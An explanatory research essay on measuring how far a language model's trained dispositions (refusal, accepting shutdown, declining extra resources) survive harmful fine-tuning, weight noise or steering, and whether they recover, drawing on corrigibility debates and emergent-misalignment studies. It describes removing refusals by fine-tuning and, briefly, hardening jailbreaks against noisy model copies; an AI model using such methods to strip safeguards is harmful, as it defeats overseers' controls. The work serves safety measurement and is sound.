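# Measuring basin width: dose-response experiments on whether a language model's trained dispositions hold, recover or collapse

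## What a basin is, and what it means for a disposition to recover

Companies train language models to behave in certain ways, such as refusing to help with a weapon, accepting shutdown, and leaving alone money or computing power that a task does not need. A disposition is a stable tendency of this kind that shows across many different prompts. Training creates it, and later training can weaken or remove it. Basin width measures how much change a disposition can withstand. The term comes from picturing the model as a marble in a hollow, and it can mean either how far researchers can push a model before its behavior changes or how far they can push it and still get the behavior back.

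### Weights, fine-tuning and judges

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Its behavior depends on numbers called weights, usually billions of them. The weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point, θ, in a space with one dimension per weight. A copy of the model with slightly different weights is a nearby point.

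Training moves the point. At each step an algorithm called gradient descent takes a batch of example texts, works out how the model's error on them (the loss, L) would change with each weight, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the step size. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a finished model with a smaller, more specialized set of examples.

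Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. To a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in the model, for example, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. The original matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the thin pair about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. The sum has the same shape as the original, so a model after LoRA training is still a point in the same space, though LoRA can reach only some of the points that full fine-tuning can.

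To measure a disposition, researchers give the model a fixed set of prompts and count the answers that show the intended behavior. If 184 of 200 do, the aligned rate is 92 percent. For harmful requests, researchers often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of requests the model complies with, so lower is safer. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so a second language model, called the judge, often scores them from written instructions. The judge's mistakes affect the aligned rate.

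A perturbation is a deliberate change to the model that tests the disposition. It can be random noise in the weights, fine-tuning on harmful examples, or steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals while it runs. The dose is the size of the perturbation in a stated unit. Since no aligned rate stays exactly constant, researchers also need to agree beforehand on a margin, which is the largest drop in the rate that they will treat as unimportant.

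### Two meanings of "basin"

In the first, static sense, a basin is a region of weight space in which behavior stays the same. If b(θ) is the aligned rate at a point θ, θ₀ is the original model and m is the margin, the basin is every θ with b(θ) ≥ b(θ₀) − m. The "safety basins" that researchers map by adding noise to weights are basins in this sense. The matching measurement is the static width, the largest dose at which the disposition is still within the margin when tested right after the perturbation.

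The second meaning comes from the study of dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to a rule. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) defines the basin of attraction of a state as the set of starting points from which the system converges to that state. The paper illustrates this with a marble on a hilly track under honey, which is thick enough that the marble creeps downhill without overshooting. A marble pushed partway up the side of its valley creeps back, but one pushed over the crest ends up somewhere else.

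This definition needs a rule for how the system moves, and a different rule can give a different basin for the same set of points. For a language model, the rule is usually further training on specified data. The same weights may move back toward refusal when trained on one data set and away from it when trained on another. To measure recovery width, researchers therefore follow the perturbation with a specified recovery phase, such as further training without the harmful content. The recovery width is the largest dose from which the disposition returns to within the margin after that phase.

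A one-dimensional toy case shows how much the two widths can differ. Suppose the model's position is a single number x, the original model is at x = 0, and the dose is the distance of the push.

| System | Behavior holds out to | Each recovery step | Static width | Recovery width, 3 steps | Recovery width, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 10 | leaves x alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bowl | 10 | halves x | 10 | 80 | 640 |
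| Funnel | 1 | halves x | 1 | 8 | 64 |

A static test cannot distinguish the plateau from the bowl, because the behavior holds in both after a push of 8. The difference appears when a second push of 8 follows three recovery steps. The plateau system ends up at 16, outside the region, while the bowl system has slid back to 1 before the second push and reaches only 9, still inside it. The funnel, in contrast, loses the behavior at a push of 2 but regains it one step later.

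The plateau has a recovery width of 10 even though nothing in it recovers, because a marble that never left the region is still there at the end. The evidence of a pull lies in the excess of recovery width over static width. (The bowl and the funnel have no rim here, so their recovery widths grow for as long as the phase lasts. A real system may well have one.)

Ecology has an analogue of the plateau. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, described predator-prey models whose cycles repeat from wherever they start and don't converge on a common cycle. He called this neutral stability and compared it to a frictionless pendulum.

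### Resisting a disturbance and returning after it

Ecologists faced the same ambiguity. In 1973 Holling proposed reserving *stability* for the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and *resilience* for the ability to absorb change and persist. A system can have one without much of the other. In the forests of eastern Canada, the spruce budworm is very rare for long stretches, multiplies after a run of dry years, destroys much of the mature fir and then crashes. By Holling's definitions, this system is highly unstable but enormously resilient, because the insect and the trees persist.

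*Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) distinguishes two meanings of resilience. Engineering resilience covers both resistance to disturbance and speed of return. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before it shifts into another regime. Neither term separates resistance from return, which have to be measured separately in experiments on language models. Static width measures resistance, and recovery width measures return where it exceeds static width.

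Lakes show both resistance and return. In a reconstruction that Holling retells, one small Italian crater lake resisted change up to a limit. Its productivity stayed low while the land around it went from steppe to grassland to forest, but the lake changed abruptly when the Romans built the Via Cassia nearby, around 171 BC, and subtly altered the flow of water. Other lakes, changed by years of sewage, gradually returned toward less extreme conditions once people diverted the sewage. How slowly they returned depended on how much nutrient had built up in the sediment.

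Fast recovery from a small push is a poor guide to basin width. Menck and colleagues show this with a simple model of the Amazon. Forest cover C changes at the rate r(1 − C)C − xC while it is above a critical threshold. Below the threshold, growth stops and only the loss, −xC, remains. The forest settles at C = 1 − x/r and recovers from small losses at a speed set by r − x, which does not depend on the threshold. If r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest settles at 80 percent cover. With the threshold at 30 percent, it can lose anything short of 50 percentage points and regrow. In a drier climate, with the threshold at 70 percent, the limit is 10 points. Yet the forest recovers from small clearings equally fast in both climates. For language models, it follows that quick recovery from a mild fine-tune is weak evidence of recovery from a heavy one, so experiments have to increase the dose up to the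 point of failure.

Whether a system recovers depends on the direction of a perturbation as well as its size. Menck and colleagues argue that in a system with many variables, nobody can identify the single most relevant direction for measuring a basin's width, so they estimate its volume instead. They draw many starting points at random from a chosen part of the state space, run the system from each and calculate the share that returns. With 500 starting points, the standard error is below 0.023. The method carries over to language models in principle, but each draw would require a perturbation and a training run. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) also points out that the result depends on a class of perturbations fixed in advance, and that a single number describes a basin badly. A width for a language model is therefore always relative to a type of perturbation.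 For example, a model may keep refusing after a large random perturbation but stop refusing after a much smaller one produced by harmful fine-tuning.

A basin's width also depends on the time allowed for recovery. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) proposes measures that count only part of the basin. One of them, which the paper applies to a model of the global carbon cycle, counts a return only if it happens within a desirable interval. The funnel in the table has a recovery width of 8 or 64, depending on how long one waits.

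### Christiano's claim and its critics

AI safety uses "basin" in a separate sense that predates the weight experiments. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls an AI system corrigible if it helps its overseers find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, and remain in control. He claims that corrigibility marks out a "broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes."

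Christiano's argument starts from agents that build or modify other agents. An agent will generally want its successors to share its own preferences, so if those preferences are a distorted copy of the overseer's, the distortion persists or grows. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the *overseer's* preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve, and acts on that. Many slightly wrong starting points would then lead to the same place. Christiano compares such an agent to a system walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than on a balance beam, where any slip will topple it.

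He acknowledges that some perturbations that look small would still push the agent out of the basin, and that the basin protects only systems that do not jump to a different part of the landscape. He also excludes agents that defer only as a means to their own long-term goals, since for such agents a slight difference in values makes the agent and overseer adversaries.

*0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), which proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, describes a version that relies more on humans. An almost-corrigible system does not protect its current goals, so it should help its creators modify it, and their modifications gradually make it truly corrigible.

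Gillen (2025) makes the most direct attack on the idea in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He argues that the basin is an abstract name for ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, find a fault, understand it and fix it. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must deliver a ship that survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests expose the leaks, but the hard part is modeling how the ocean differs from the lake, and Gillen argues that nobody has the theory to do this for AI. Machine learning makes the problem worse because the easy way to remove a bad behavior is to train against examples of it, and developers then cannot tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test. He concludes that this route to a corrigible general AI is "near guaranteed to fail".

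Commenters on the post disagreed. One asked why an AI could not notice a problem in itself while it was still well disposed, and report it. Gillen granted that such a middle ground can exist but thought most of his examples were closer to all-or-nothing. He said a person who sees that a habit works against them usually stops endorsing it at once. The commenter replied that even then people often take a long time to change the habit, and that religious believers tend to lose their faith in stages. Neither has experiments that settle this. Gillen says his estimate comes from working through imagined designs and forming a gut-level judgment. His point about training against visible failures holds without the estimate, and it applies directly to any experiment that restores a disposition by fine-tuning and then checks the result with similar prompts.

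A developer who moves to a new architecture or training recipe may also make a change too large for Christiano's ravine to cover. Distance is ambiguous too, because two systems can be similarly corrigible but have very different weights, and a small change in weights can produce a large change in corrigibility. Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, raises a different difficulty, which is that the overseer's own values may be distorted, so a system that reliably returned to them would return to the wrong values. One reply to Dai suggests that such a basin may be very thin along some dimensions and thick along others.

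Christiano's claim requires the agent's own choices to drive the return, or, in Harms's version, at least to assist it. In a weight experiment, the model makes no such choices. Researchers perturb it and pick the data for the recovery phase, and gradient descent moves the weights regardless of what the model would have preferred. Whether refusal comes back depends on the weights, the data and the optimizer, so neither result would confirm or refute Christiano's claim. A test of his claim would have to let the perturbed model make some of the decisions, such as selecting its successor's training data, and then check whether the successor is closer to what the overseer wanted.

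### Why frozen weights cannot restore themselves

Answering prompts does not normally change a language model's weights. Its measured aligned rate may still vary from one test to the next, because models usually pick their words partly at random and judges make mistakes. If a perturbed model scores 70 percent on Monday and 74 percent on Friday, it has not recovered if its weights are the same on both days.

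Some changes that involve no training can look like recovery. A model may begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse, but that change is limited to one conversation. If the perturbation was steering, the old behavior returns when the researchers turn the steering off, because the weights never changed.

Every claim of recovery has to specify the data, training method and number of steps that produced it. A disposition counts as restored if this process brings it back within the margin of a zero-dose control, a copy that got the same amount of training without the harmful content. If the process does not repair the loss, the result is a collapse, but only relative to that process, since a longer one or one with better data might have succeeded. Even rebound, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to move back toward its earlier behavior, appears only with further training.

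## The perturbation-and-recovery experiment, step by step

To show that a disposition recovered, researchers have to measure it before and after a stated recovery phase and compare it with a control both times. The experiment runs as follows:

1. Choose the disposition, write the tests and set the margin.
2. Perturb copies of one model at several doses, and train a zero-dose control alongside them.
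3. Test every copy at once.
4. Put every copy, the control included, through the same recovery phase.
5. Test every copy again on a schedule set in advance.

A copy can go straight from the first test into recovery, and researchers can duplicate it to try several kinds of recovery. Training takes most of the compute. Five doses and a control, each repeated with three random seeds (which set the order of the examples and other chance elements of training), require 18 perturbation runs. Putting each resulting copy through four kinds of recovery adds 72 more.

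### Tests and margin

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. His self-interest test measures whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needs. It has 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. A judge labels each answer as seeking the extra resource, declining it or hedging, and only declining counts as aligned. Researchers have to decide how to count hedging before they see any results, because afterwards they could raise the aligned rate by deciding that hedging is acceptable.

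Choosing a test because it showed a large effect causes a similar problem, since luck probably contributed to the effect. Kaplan first tried seven dimensions of behavior, kept the two that had shifted most clearly, and wrote new questions for them. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the aligned rate on self-interest by about 18 points in the preliminary run and by 12 points on the new questions.

The margin should also be set before measuring, for the same reason. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference for "no effect" but acknowledges that he did not fix it in advance. The margin also has to be wide enough for the test to detect a drop of that size. When Kaplan sampled each copy's answers twice, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, even though the copy had not changed. With 30 questions, the smallest drop he could reliably detect was about 3 points in Qwen when it reasoned before answering,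 but 6.5 to 11 points in Llama and in Qwen without reasoning. He estimates that detecting a 5-point drop in the latter cases would take 50 to 140 questions.

### Doses and the zero-dose control

Each of Kaplan's training sets held 6,000 questions with answers. To raise the dose, he replaced correct answers with harmful answers to the same questions, so the amount of training stayed the same. Each larger dose kept the harmful answers from every smaller one. If researchers instead add harmful examples to a fixed harmless set, a higher dose also means longer training, and they cannot tell whether the harmful examples or the extra training caused the damage.

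The control matters because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a disposition too. Kaplan's unmodified Qwen refused 87 percent of harmful requests. The control, trained only on correct medical advice, refused 79 percent, and the copy trained only on harmful advice refused 62 percent. Without the control, the whole 25-point drop from 87 to 62 might be attributed to the harmful advice, even though refusals also fell after training on correct advice. That smaller drop might be noise, since this test had just 35 requests.

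Kaplan also tested the unmodified model in every session. Its scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, enough to make a small loss look large or to hide it. Results also vary with the training seed, so an important dose needs at least two copies of the model trained with different seeds.

### The immediate test

The immediate test shows whether a disposition was lost and then recovered or, as on the plateau in the toy case, was never lost. Its timing has to be the same for every copy, because two copies with the same harmful share receive different doses if one trains for longer. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes models that became misaligned on unrelated questions after 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code. Stopping at step 8 preserved both their performance on the coding task and their alignment.

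### The same recovery phase for every copy

Recovery training can also change the control, the copy that never saw any harmful data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) describes the elasticity of language models, their tendency to return toward the behavior they had after pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Training meant to restore refusals may therefore reduce them in the control. Suppose the control's refusal rate falls from 90 to 84 percent during recovery training while a perturbed copy's rises from 70 to 82. With a margin of 5 points, the copy counts as restored because it is only 2 points below the control's current rate, although it is 8 points below the old one. Comparing with the old rate can also make a copy look restored when it isn't. If the recovery data contain many refusals and raise the control's rate to 96 percent, a copy at 86 is only 4 points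 below the old rate but 10 points below the current one.

Soil ecologists guard against this by comparing disturbed samples with controls twice. *Dormancy dynamics and dispersal contribute to soil microbiome resilience* measures the resilience of a disturbed soil sample using its difference from the controls at the start and end of the recovery period.

Features of the recovery data unrelated to the disposition can also distort the results. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misaligned answers, and the second round of risky advice did not bring them back. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice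 could misalign the model a second time. Researchers can attribute a recovery to the content of the data only if the recovery examples match the harmful ones in length and format.

### Four kinds of recovery data

Different recovery data answer different questions, and the same copy may pass with one kind and fail with another.

| Recovery data | Question | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, such as encyclopedia articles | Does the disposition return when nothing in the data concerns it? | The model may drift toward pre-training behavior, which may lack the disposition |
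| Benign instructions with helpful answers | Would ordinary further fine-tuning bring it back? | The answers may themselves display the disposition |
| The original alignment data | How cheaply can a developer reinstall it? | A model that never had the disposition might learn it just as fast |
| The model's own outputs | Does the model's own behavior carry it back? | Without selection there is almost nothing to learn, and with selection the rule for selecting does the work |

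Neutral data give the purest test of a pull, because any systematic movement has to come mostly from the state of the model. The movement need not be toward safety. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, took models that had only been through pre-training, trained them to answer malicious prompts safely and then switched to Alpaca, a general set of instructions unrelated to safety. The share of safe answers fell, and it fell faster when the safety examples had been narrow and repetitive. Here safety was the recent addition, and it was what the models lost. (The data were not wholly neutral for these models, since the researchers had also used Alpaca to warm them up before the safety training.)

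Training on benign instructions is closer to what developers do. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chat examples. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, although some returned when the prompt resembled the coding data. Training on Alpaca instead gave consistent results. The chat answers came from GPT-4.1 before any harmful training, so each one also showed how an aligned model responds. This phase is therefore a fair test of whether such training can repair a model, but weak evidence that the model had any tendency to return by itself.

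Targeted correction can be quick. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a small number of correct answers, from the same subject area or a different one, suppressed the misalignment that vulnerable code had caused. The paper limits this finding to that type of misalignment.

When a perturbed model is retrained on the original alignment data, it is hard to tell whether the disposition is returning or being learned again. Huang and colleagues trained models toward a behavior for varying lengths of time, reversed the training, and picked checkpoints (saved copies from partway through a run) whose scores were back near the starting baseline. They then trained these on the first data set again. All began with about the same score, but those with more of the earlier training relearned faster, across tests of safety, misalignment and the sentiment of film reviews, so the first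 training had left some effect that the scores didn't capture. A recovery experiment can use this method by adding a copy that never had the disposition but starts at the same aligned rate. If the perturbed copy improves no faster than this one, the data taught the disposition afresh.

Training on a model's own outputs has an odd property. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y. Training on y pushes the weights in the direction ∇log p(y), which makes y more likely. If the model draws its answers from p, the average push is

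Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The pushes cancel, and only random jitter remains. Dubiński and colleagues ran into this in another of their experiments. To avoid negligible updates, they discarded every answer containing a word that began with the letter "a". A recovery phase of this kind therefore needs a rule for choosing which outputs to keep, and the rule determines where the model goes. If a researcher keeps only the refusals, the researcher is supplying the pull. Only if the perturbed model itself chooses does the phase begin to bear on Christiano's claim.

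### When to test again

A single test after the perturbation measures only one point in the recovery. *Defining and quantifying the resilience of responses to disturbance* (Todman, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four aspects of recovery in soils: how far a function returns toward its reference level, how long it takes to settle, how fast it changes, and how much of the function the soil delivers in total along the way. Two model copies may both end at 85 percent, one after 100 recovery examples and the other after 10,000. A third may reach 88 percent and then sink to 80. Researchers who tested only at the end would treat the first two as equal, and those who tested only in the middle would call the third restored.

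Much of the change can come within the first few dozen examples, so it makes sense to space the tests at roughly threefold intervals, for instance at 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples. Researchers can test checkpoints from a single run or, as Dubiński and colleagues did, carry out a separate run for each amount. Checkpoints take less compute, but many training runs shrink the step size toward zero near the end, so a checkpoint at example 100 of a long run differs from the model produced by a full run of 100 examples. If the aligned rate is still rising at the last test, the measured recovery width is a lower bound.

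### Widths and the recovery fraction

Let A(d) be the aligned rate right after a perturbation of dose d, and let R(d) be the aligned rate after the recovery phase. A(0) and R(0) are the control's rates at the same two times, and m is the margin.

- The static width is the largest dose d for which A(d) ≥ A(0) − m.
- The recovery width is the largest dose d for which R(d) ≥ R(0) − m.
- The initial loss at dose d is A(0) − A(d), and the remaining loss is R(0) − R(d).
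- The recovery fraction is the regained loss divided by the initial loss, or 1 − (remaining loss ÷ initial loss).

A recovery fraction of 1 means full return, 0 means the gap between the copy and the control did not change overall during the phase, and a negative value means the gap grew.

The largest tested dose that passed is a poor estimate of either width. Toxicologists have long used its equivalent, the highest tested dose without evidence of harm. *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process* points out that this figure depends heavily on the spacing between doses and is often higher in studies with few animals, because these miss real harm. Too little data would likewise tend to make a basin look wider than it is. Toxicologists can instead use the benchmark dose, for which they fix a change in the response beforehand and use the whole curve to estimate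 the dose that produces it. Researchers can measure static width the same way, using the margin as the fixed change and estimating the crossing point between tested doses.

### Fitting a curve

The usual curve for a response that declines from one level to another is the four-parameter log-logistic:

y(d) = c + (y₀ − c) / (1 + (d/ED50)^h)

Here y(d) is the aligned rate at dose d, y₀ is the rate at dose zero, and c is the floor that the rate approaches as the dose grows. ED50 is the dose that produces half the maximal loss. At that dose the denominator equals 2, so the rate lies halfway between y₀ and c. The exponent h sets the steepness, and a curve with a large h is a cliff. To go from 10 percent of the maximal loss to 90 percent, the dose must grow by a factor of 81^(1/h), which is 81 for h = 1, 9 for h = 2 and about 1.6 for h = 10.

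Setting y(d) equal to y₀ − m and solving for the dose gives the width:

width = ED50 × (m / (y₀ − c − m))^(1/h)

The same formula serves for both widths, with one curve for the immediate rates and another for the rates after recovery.

*Dose-Response Analysis Using R* (Ritz, Baty and colleagues, 2015) describes how to fit such curves. Software starts from guessed values and adjusts them to fit the data as closely as possible, but bad guesses can keep it from converging. For a language model, the control's rate is a natural first guess for y₀, and the rate at the highest dose is a natural first guess for c. For very small data sets (fewer than 15 to 20 observations), Ritz and colleagues suggest estimating the logarithm of ED50 instead of ED50. Five doses and a control give six average rates for four unknowns, so the fit will look good almost regardless of whether the dose-response model is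 right.

They also distinguish a relative effective dose, which depends on the fitted floor, from an absolute one, which is the dose at which the response reaches a stated level. For yes-or-no outcomes, they consider the absolute dose usually more relevant. The distinction matters when the dose is a share of harmful data, because the share can't exceed 100 percent. If the aligned rate is still falling at that point, the floor c is an extrapolation, and so is the relative ED50.

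### Placing the doses

Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026), in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, recommend eight main doses spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale around the best guess for ED50, each about 2.7 times the one below. They add a control and the largest feasible dose, each with about a fifth of all observations, because these two determine the top and bottom of the curve. If the guess is 500 harmful examples, the eight doses are roughly 15, 41, 112, 303, 824, 2,240, 6,090 and 16,560. The design still works when the guess is fairly wrong. It suits counts of examples or training steps better than shares of harmful data, because 2.7 times a guess of 50 percent is more than 100 percent.

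A sharp drop in alignment can fall entirely between two neighboring doses. With h = 10, nearly the whole loss happens while the dose grows by a factor of 1.6, so a grid in which each dose is 2.7 times the last may show full alignment at one dose and none at the next. A steep curve and a very steep curve fit such data equally well, and the data show only that ED50 lies between those two doses.

The doses are best chosen in two rounds. The first round tests a few widely spaced doses to find the highest that passes and the lowest that fails. The second trains further copies at doses between those two, each halving the gap. Kaplan did something similar for Qwen with reasoning on. He found no detectable loss of self-interest alignment up to 75 percent harmful data, then located the drop in a later experiment at 90, 95 and 99 percent. The two doses at the edges of the gap are worth repeating with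 a new seed before each halving, because one unlucky training run could direct the search to the wrong range.

Measuring the recovery width requires doses well beyond the static width. If researchers stop at the dose where the immediate test first fails, every copy may recover, and they learn only that the recovery width is at least that large. They have to keep raising the dose until copies fail to recover as well, then test extra doses between the last recovery and the first failure to recover.

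### When the curve is not monotone

More harmful training data does not always produce more harmful answers. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with benign chat in different proportions and tested the models with a prompt that resembled the coding data. The overall rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of code. On some individual questions, however, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and on others misaligned answers appeared abruptly past a threshold. To check this, they trained six copies at each of three shares and found that the difference between peak and trough was larger than chance would explain.

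When a curve bends back, the first step is to train more copies at the doses around the bend. If the bend persists, the results for individual questions may show that the average combines several patterns. Incoherence can also cause a bend. A heavily damaged model that produces gibberish doesn't comply with harmful requests, so its attack success rate falls without the model becoming safer. Scoring coherence separately reveals this.

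A log-logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so fitting one to data that change direction gives a smooth but wrong result. Ritz and colleagues describe alternatives, including curves that first move in the opposite direction and a threshold model in which the response stays flat up to a certain dose and then declines. With few doses, it is safer to skip curve fitting and connect the points with straight lines. Width also needs a stricter definition than "the largest dose that passes", because that dose might lie beyond a dip in the aligned rate. The width should end where the aligned rate *first* leaves the margin, with any later return reported separately.

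### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Researchers fine-tune copies of a model on data with different proportions of harmful examples, then put every copy through the same recovery phase. The control scores 90 percent throughout, and the margin is 5 points, so a copy passes if it scores at least 85 percent.

| Harmful share | Aligned at once | Aligned after recovery | Initial loss | Remaining loss | Recovery fraction | Result |
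|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 90% | 1 | 0 | not meaningful | Held |
| 25% | 84% | 89% | 6 | 1 | 0.83 | Restored |
| 50% | 66% | 82% | 24 | 8 | 0.67 | Partly restored |
| 75% | 48% | 55% | 42 | 35 | 0.17 | Collapsed |
| 100% | 40% | 38% | 50 | 52 | −0.04 | Collapsed |

The immediate rate falls by 5 points between the 10 and 25 percent doses and reaches 85 after the first 4, so by linear interpolation the static width is 10 + (4/5) × 15 = 22 percent. After recovery, the rate falls by 7 points between the 25 and 50 percent doses and again reaches 85 after the first 4. The recovery width is therefore 25 + (4/7) × 25, or about 39 percent, and the 17-point difference between the two widths is the evidence of return.

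A log-logistic curve fitted to the immediate rates, with y₀ held at 90, has a floor near 29, an ED50 near 57 percent and h near 2.7. It gives a static width of about 24 percent, close to the interpolated value. The floor is well below 40, the lowest measured rate. Interpolation gives 51 percent as the dose that causes half the loss seen at 100 percent harmful data. The curve fitted to the rates after recovery is much steeper, with h near 5, and gives a recovery width of about 45 percent instead of the interpolated 39. The straight line used for interpolation declines steadily between 25 and 50 percent, while the curve stays nearly flat at first and then drops. At a 40 percent dose, the two predict aligned rates of about 85 and 87, so telling them apart would take a precise test.

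At the 10 percent dose, the disposition held, so there was nothing to recover, and the recovery fraction of 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 is not evidence of a perfect recovery. The initial loss was a single point, and if each rate comes from 200 independent answers, chance alone typically moves each rate by about 2 points. If the second test had come out at 88, the fraction would have been −1, and at 91 it would have been 2. If the first test had come out at 90, the initial loss would have been zero and the fraction undefined.

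The recovery fraction gradually becomes less sensitive to small shifts in score as the initial loss grows. If the second test's score shifts by 3 points either way, the fraction ranges from 0.33 to 1.33 at the 25 percent dose, but only from 0.54 to 0.79 at the 50 percent dose. A sensible rule is to report the fraction only where the initial loss is clearly larger than both the margin and the noise.

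Ecologists have an index that partly avoids this problem. *Do soil health indicators predict carbon and nitrogen functional stability* uses a formula by Orwin and Wardle, 2|D₀| / (|D₀| + |Dₓ|) − 1, where D₀ is the initial difference from the control and Dₓ is the later one. The index always lies between −1 and 1. At the 50 percent dose, it is 0.5. At the 10 percent dose, it is 1 if the later difference is zero and −0.5 if the later difference is 3 points, so it still measures noise when the initial loss is tiny.

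The labels in the last column follow rules that researchers should write down beforehand. A disposition held if it was within the margin at both tests. It was restored if it was outside the margin at the first test and within it at the second. The 25 percent dose only narrowly counts as restored rather than held, because it missed the margin by one point at the first test. The remaining doses all ended outside the margin. For these, the example uses the convention that a copy was partly restored if it regained at least half its initial loss and collapsed if it regained less. Another team might count any gain larger than the margin as partial restoration, which would move the 75 percent dose up a category because it regained 7 points. A copy that passes the first test but fails the second fits none of these labels and should be listed separately, because the recovery phase itself may have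 caused the failure.

### What has to accompany a width

The same weights can have very different widths depending on whether the model reasons before answering. With a 5-point margin, interpolating between Kaplan's doses puts Qwen's static width on self-interest at about 83 percent harmful data with reasoning and about 26 percent without it. The choice of margin also affects the width. In the invented example, raising the margin from 5 to 6 points increases the static width from 22 to 25 percent, which changes the classification of the 25 percent dose from restored to held.

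A width therefore applies only to a particular direction of perturbation, recovery phase, test, margin and follow-up time. A full statement of the invented result might read: "For harmful medical advice, the recovery width is 39 percent of the training data, with a margin of 5 points. We measured it on 200 shutdown questions with reasoning off, at the end of a recovery phase of 1,000 benign chat examples."

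## Measuring the perturbation as distance between weights

The most direct measure of dose is the distance the weights have moved. If a perturbation takes a model from θ₀ to θ, that distance is ‖θ − θ₀‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. Researchers can set this distance exactly, without training, by adding random noise. They move the model along a random direction and test its behavior at several distances. The two main studies of this kind have no recovery phase, so the basins they report are static.

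### A random direction, scaled layer by layer

Raw distance has a known flaw. A language model consists of layers, and in many networks one can double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next without changing any output. A push of fixed length is then small next to the doubled layer and large next to the halved one, although the model behaves exactly as before. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, deal with this by scaling the noise to each layer. They draw one random number per weight from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which gives a direction d. Within each layer i, they stretch or shrink the noise until it is as long as the layer's own weights:

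d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

They then add a multiple α of this direction to the model and measure

f(α) = S(θ + αd̂)

where S is the attack success rate. Since every layer moves by α times its own length, so does the whole model. At α = 0.1, the weights have moved by 10 percent of their size.

Peng and colleagues did this with four open models of 7 or 8 billion weights: Vicuna-7B-v1.5, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and the chat versions of LLaMA2 and LLaMA3. At each of 20 steps, they gave the perturbed model the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. In all four models, attack success stayed near its original level for some distance around the original weights and then rose sharply. They named the flat region the "safety basin". The same shape appeared when a judge model replaced the keyword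 search, and with a second set of requests based on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. The steepness of the edge remains uncertain because the 20 steps between −0.5 and 0.5 were about 0.05 apart.

Sample answers from LLaMA2 show how the model behaves outside the basin. At α = −0.25, it solved a two-step arithmetic problem correctly but also gave advice on creating and spreading viruses. At α = 0.25, the same distance in the opposite direction, it refused the virus request but wrongly said that the arithmetic problem did not give enough information. At α = −0.5 and α = 0.5, it produced strings of unrelated words.

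Gibberish contains no refusal phrase, so the keyword search counts it as a successful attack. Measured fluency stayed high until about |α| = 0.4, so gibberish explains only the outermost part of the curve. The LLaMA2 base model, which has had no safety training, still scored below 100 percent because it repeated the safety instructions in its prompt and the search wrongly counted the repeated words as a refusal.

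The dose-response curve can even reverse at small doses, so that adding noise to the weights makes the model look safer. This can happen when the test uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, because attackers often optimize them against one exact set of weights. Of six jailbreaks known to work on LLaMA2, four succeeded against the unmodified model, and a little noise in the weights made some of those four fail. An attacker could counter this by optimizing the prompt against several noisy copies of the model at once.

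### VISAGE measures depth

Peng and colleagues summarize each curve with a score they call VISAGE:

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], with α uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and S(α) < S_max

Here E is the average and S_max is the worst possible attack success rate, 100. The score is the average margin of safety over all the perturbed copies. They computed it along eight random directions for LLaMA2, found that the average of three was already close to the final value, and used three after that.

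An average of this kind doesn't measure width, because models with very different basins can get the same score. Suppose model A resists every attack out to |α| = 0.25 and none beyond, while model B fails under half of all attacks at every distance. Averaged over the full range, both score 50, although only A has a clear basin. The problem is worse if the condition S(α) < S_max excludes copies that have failed completely. Model A would then score 100, and so would a model that was safe only out to 0.05. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and list a measure of width as future work.

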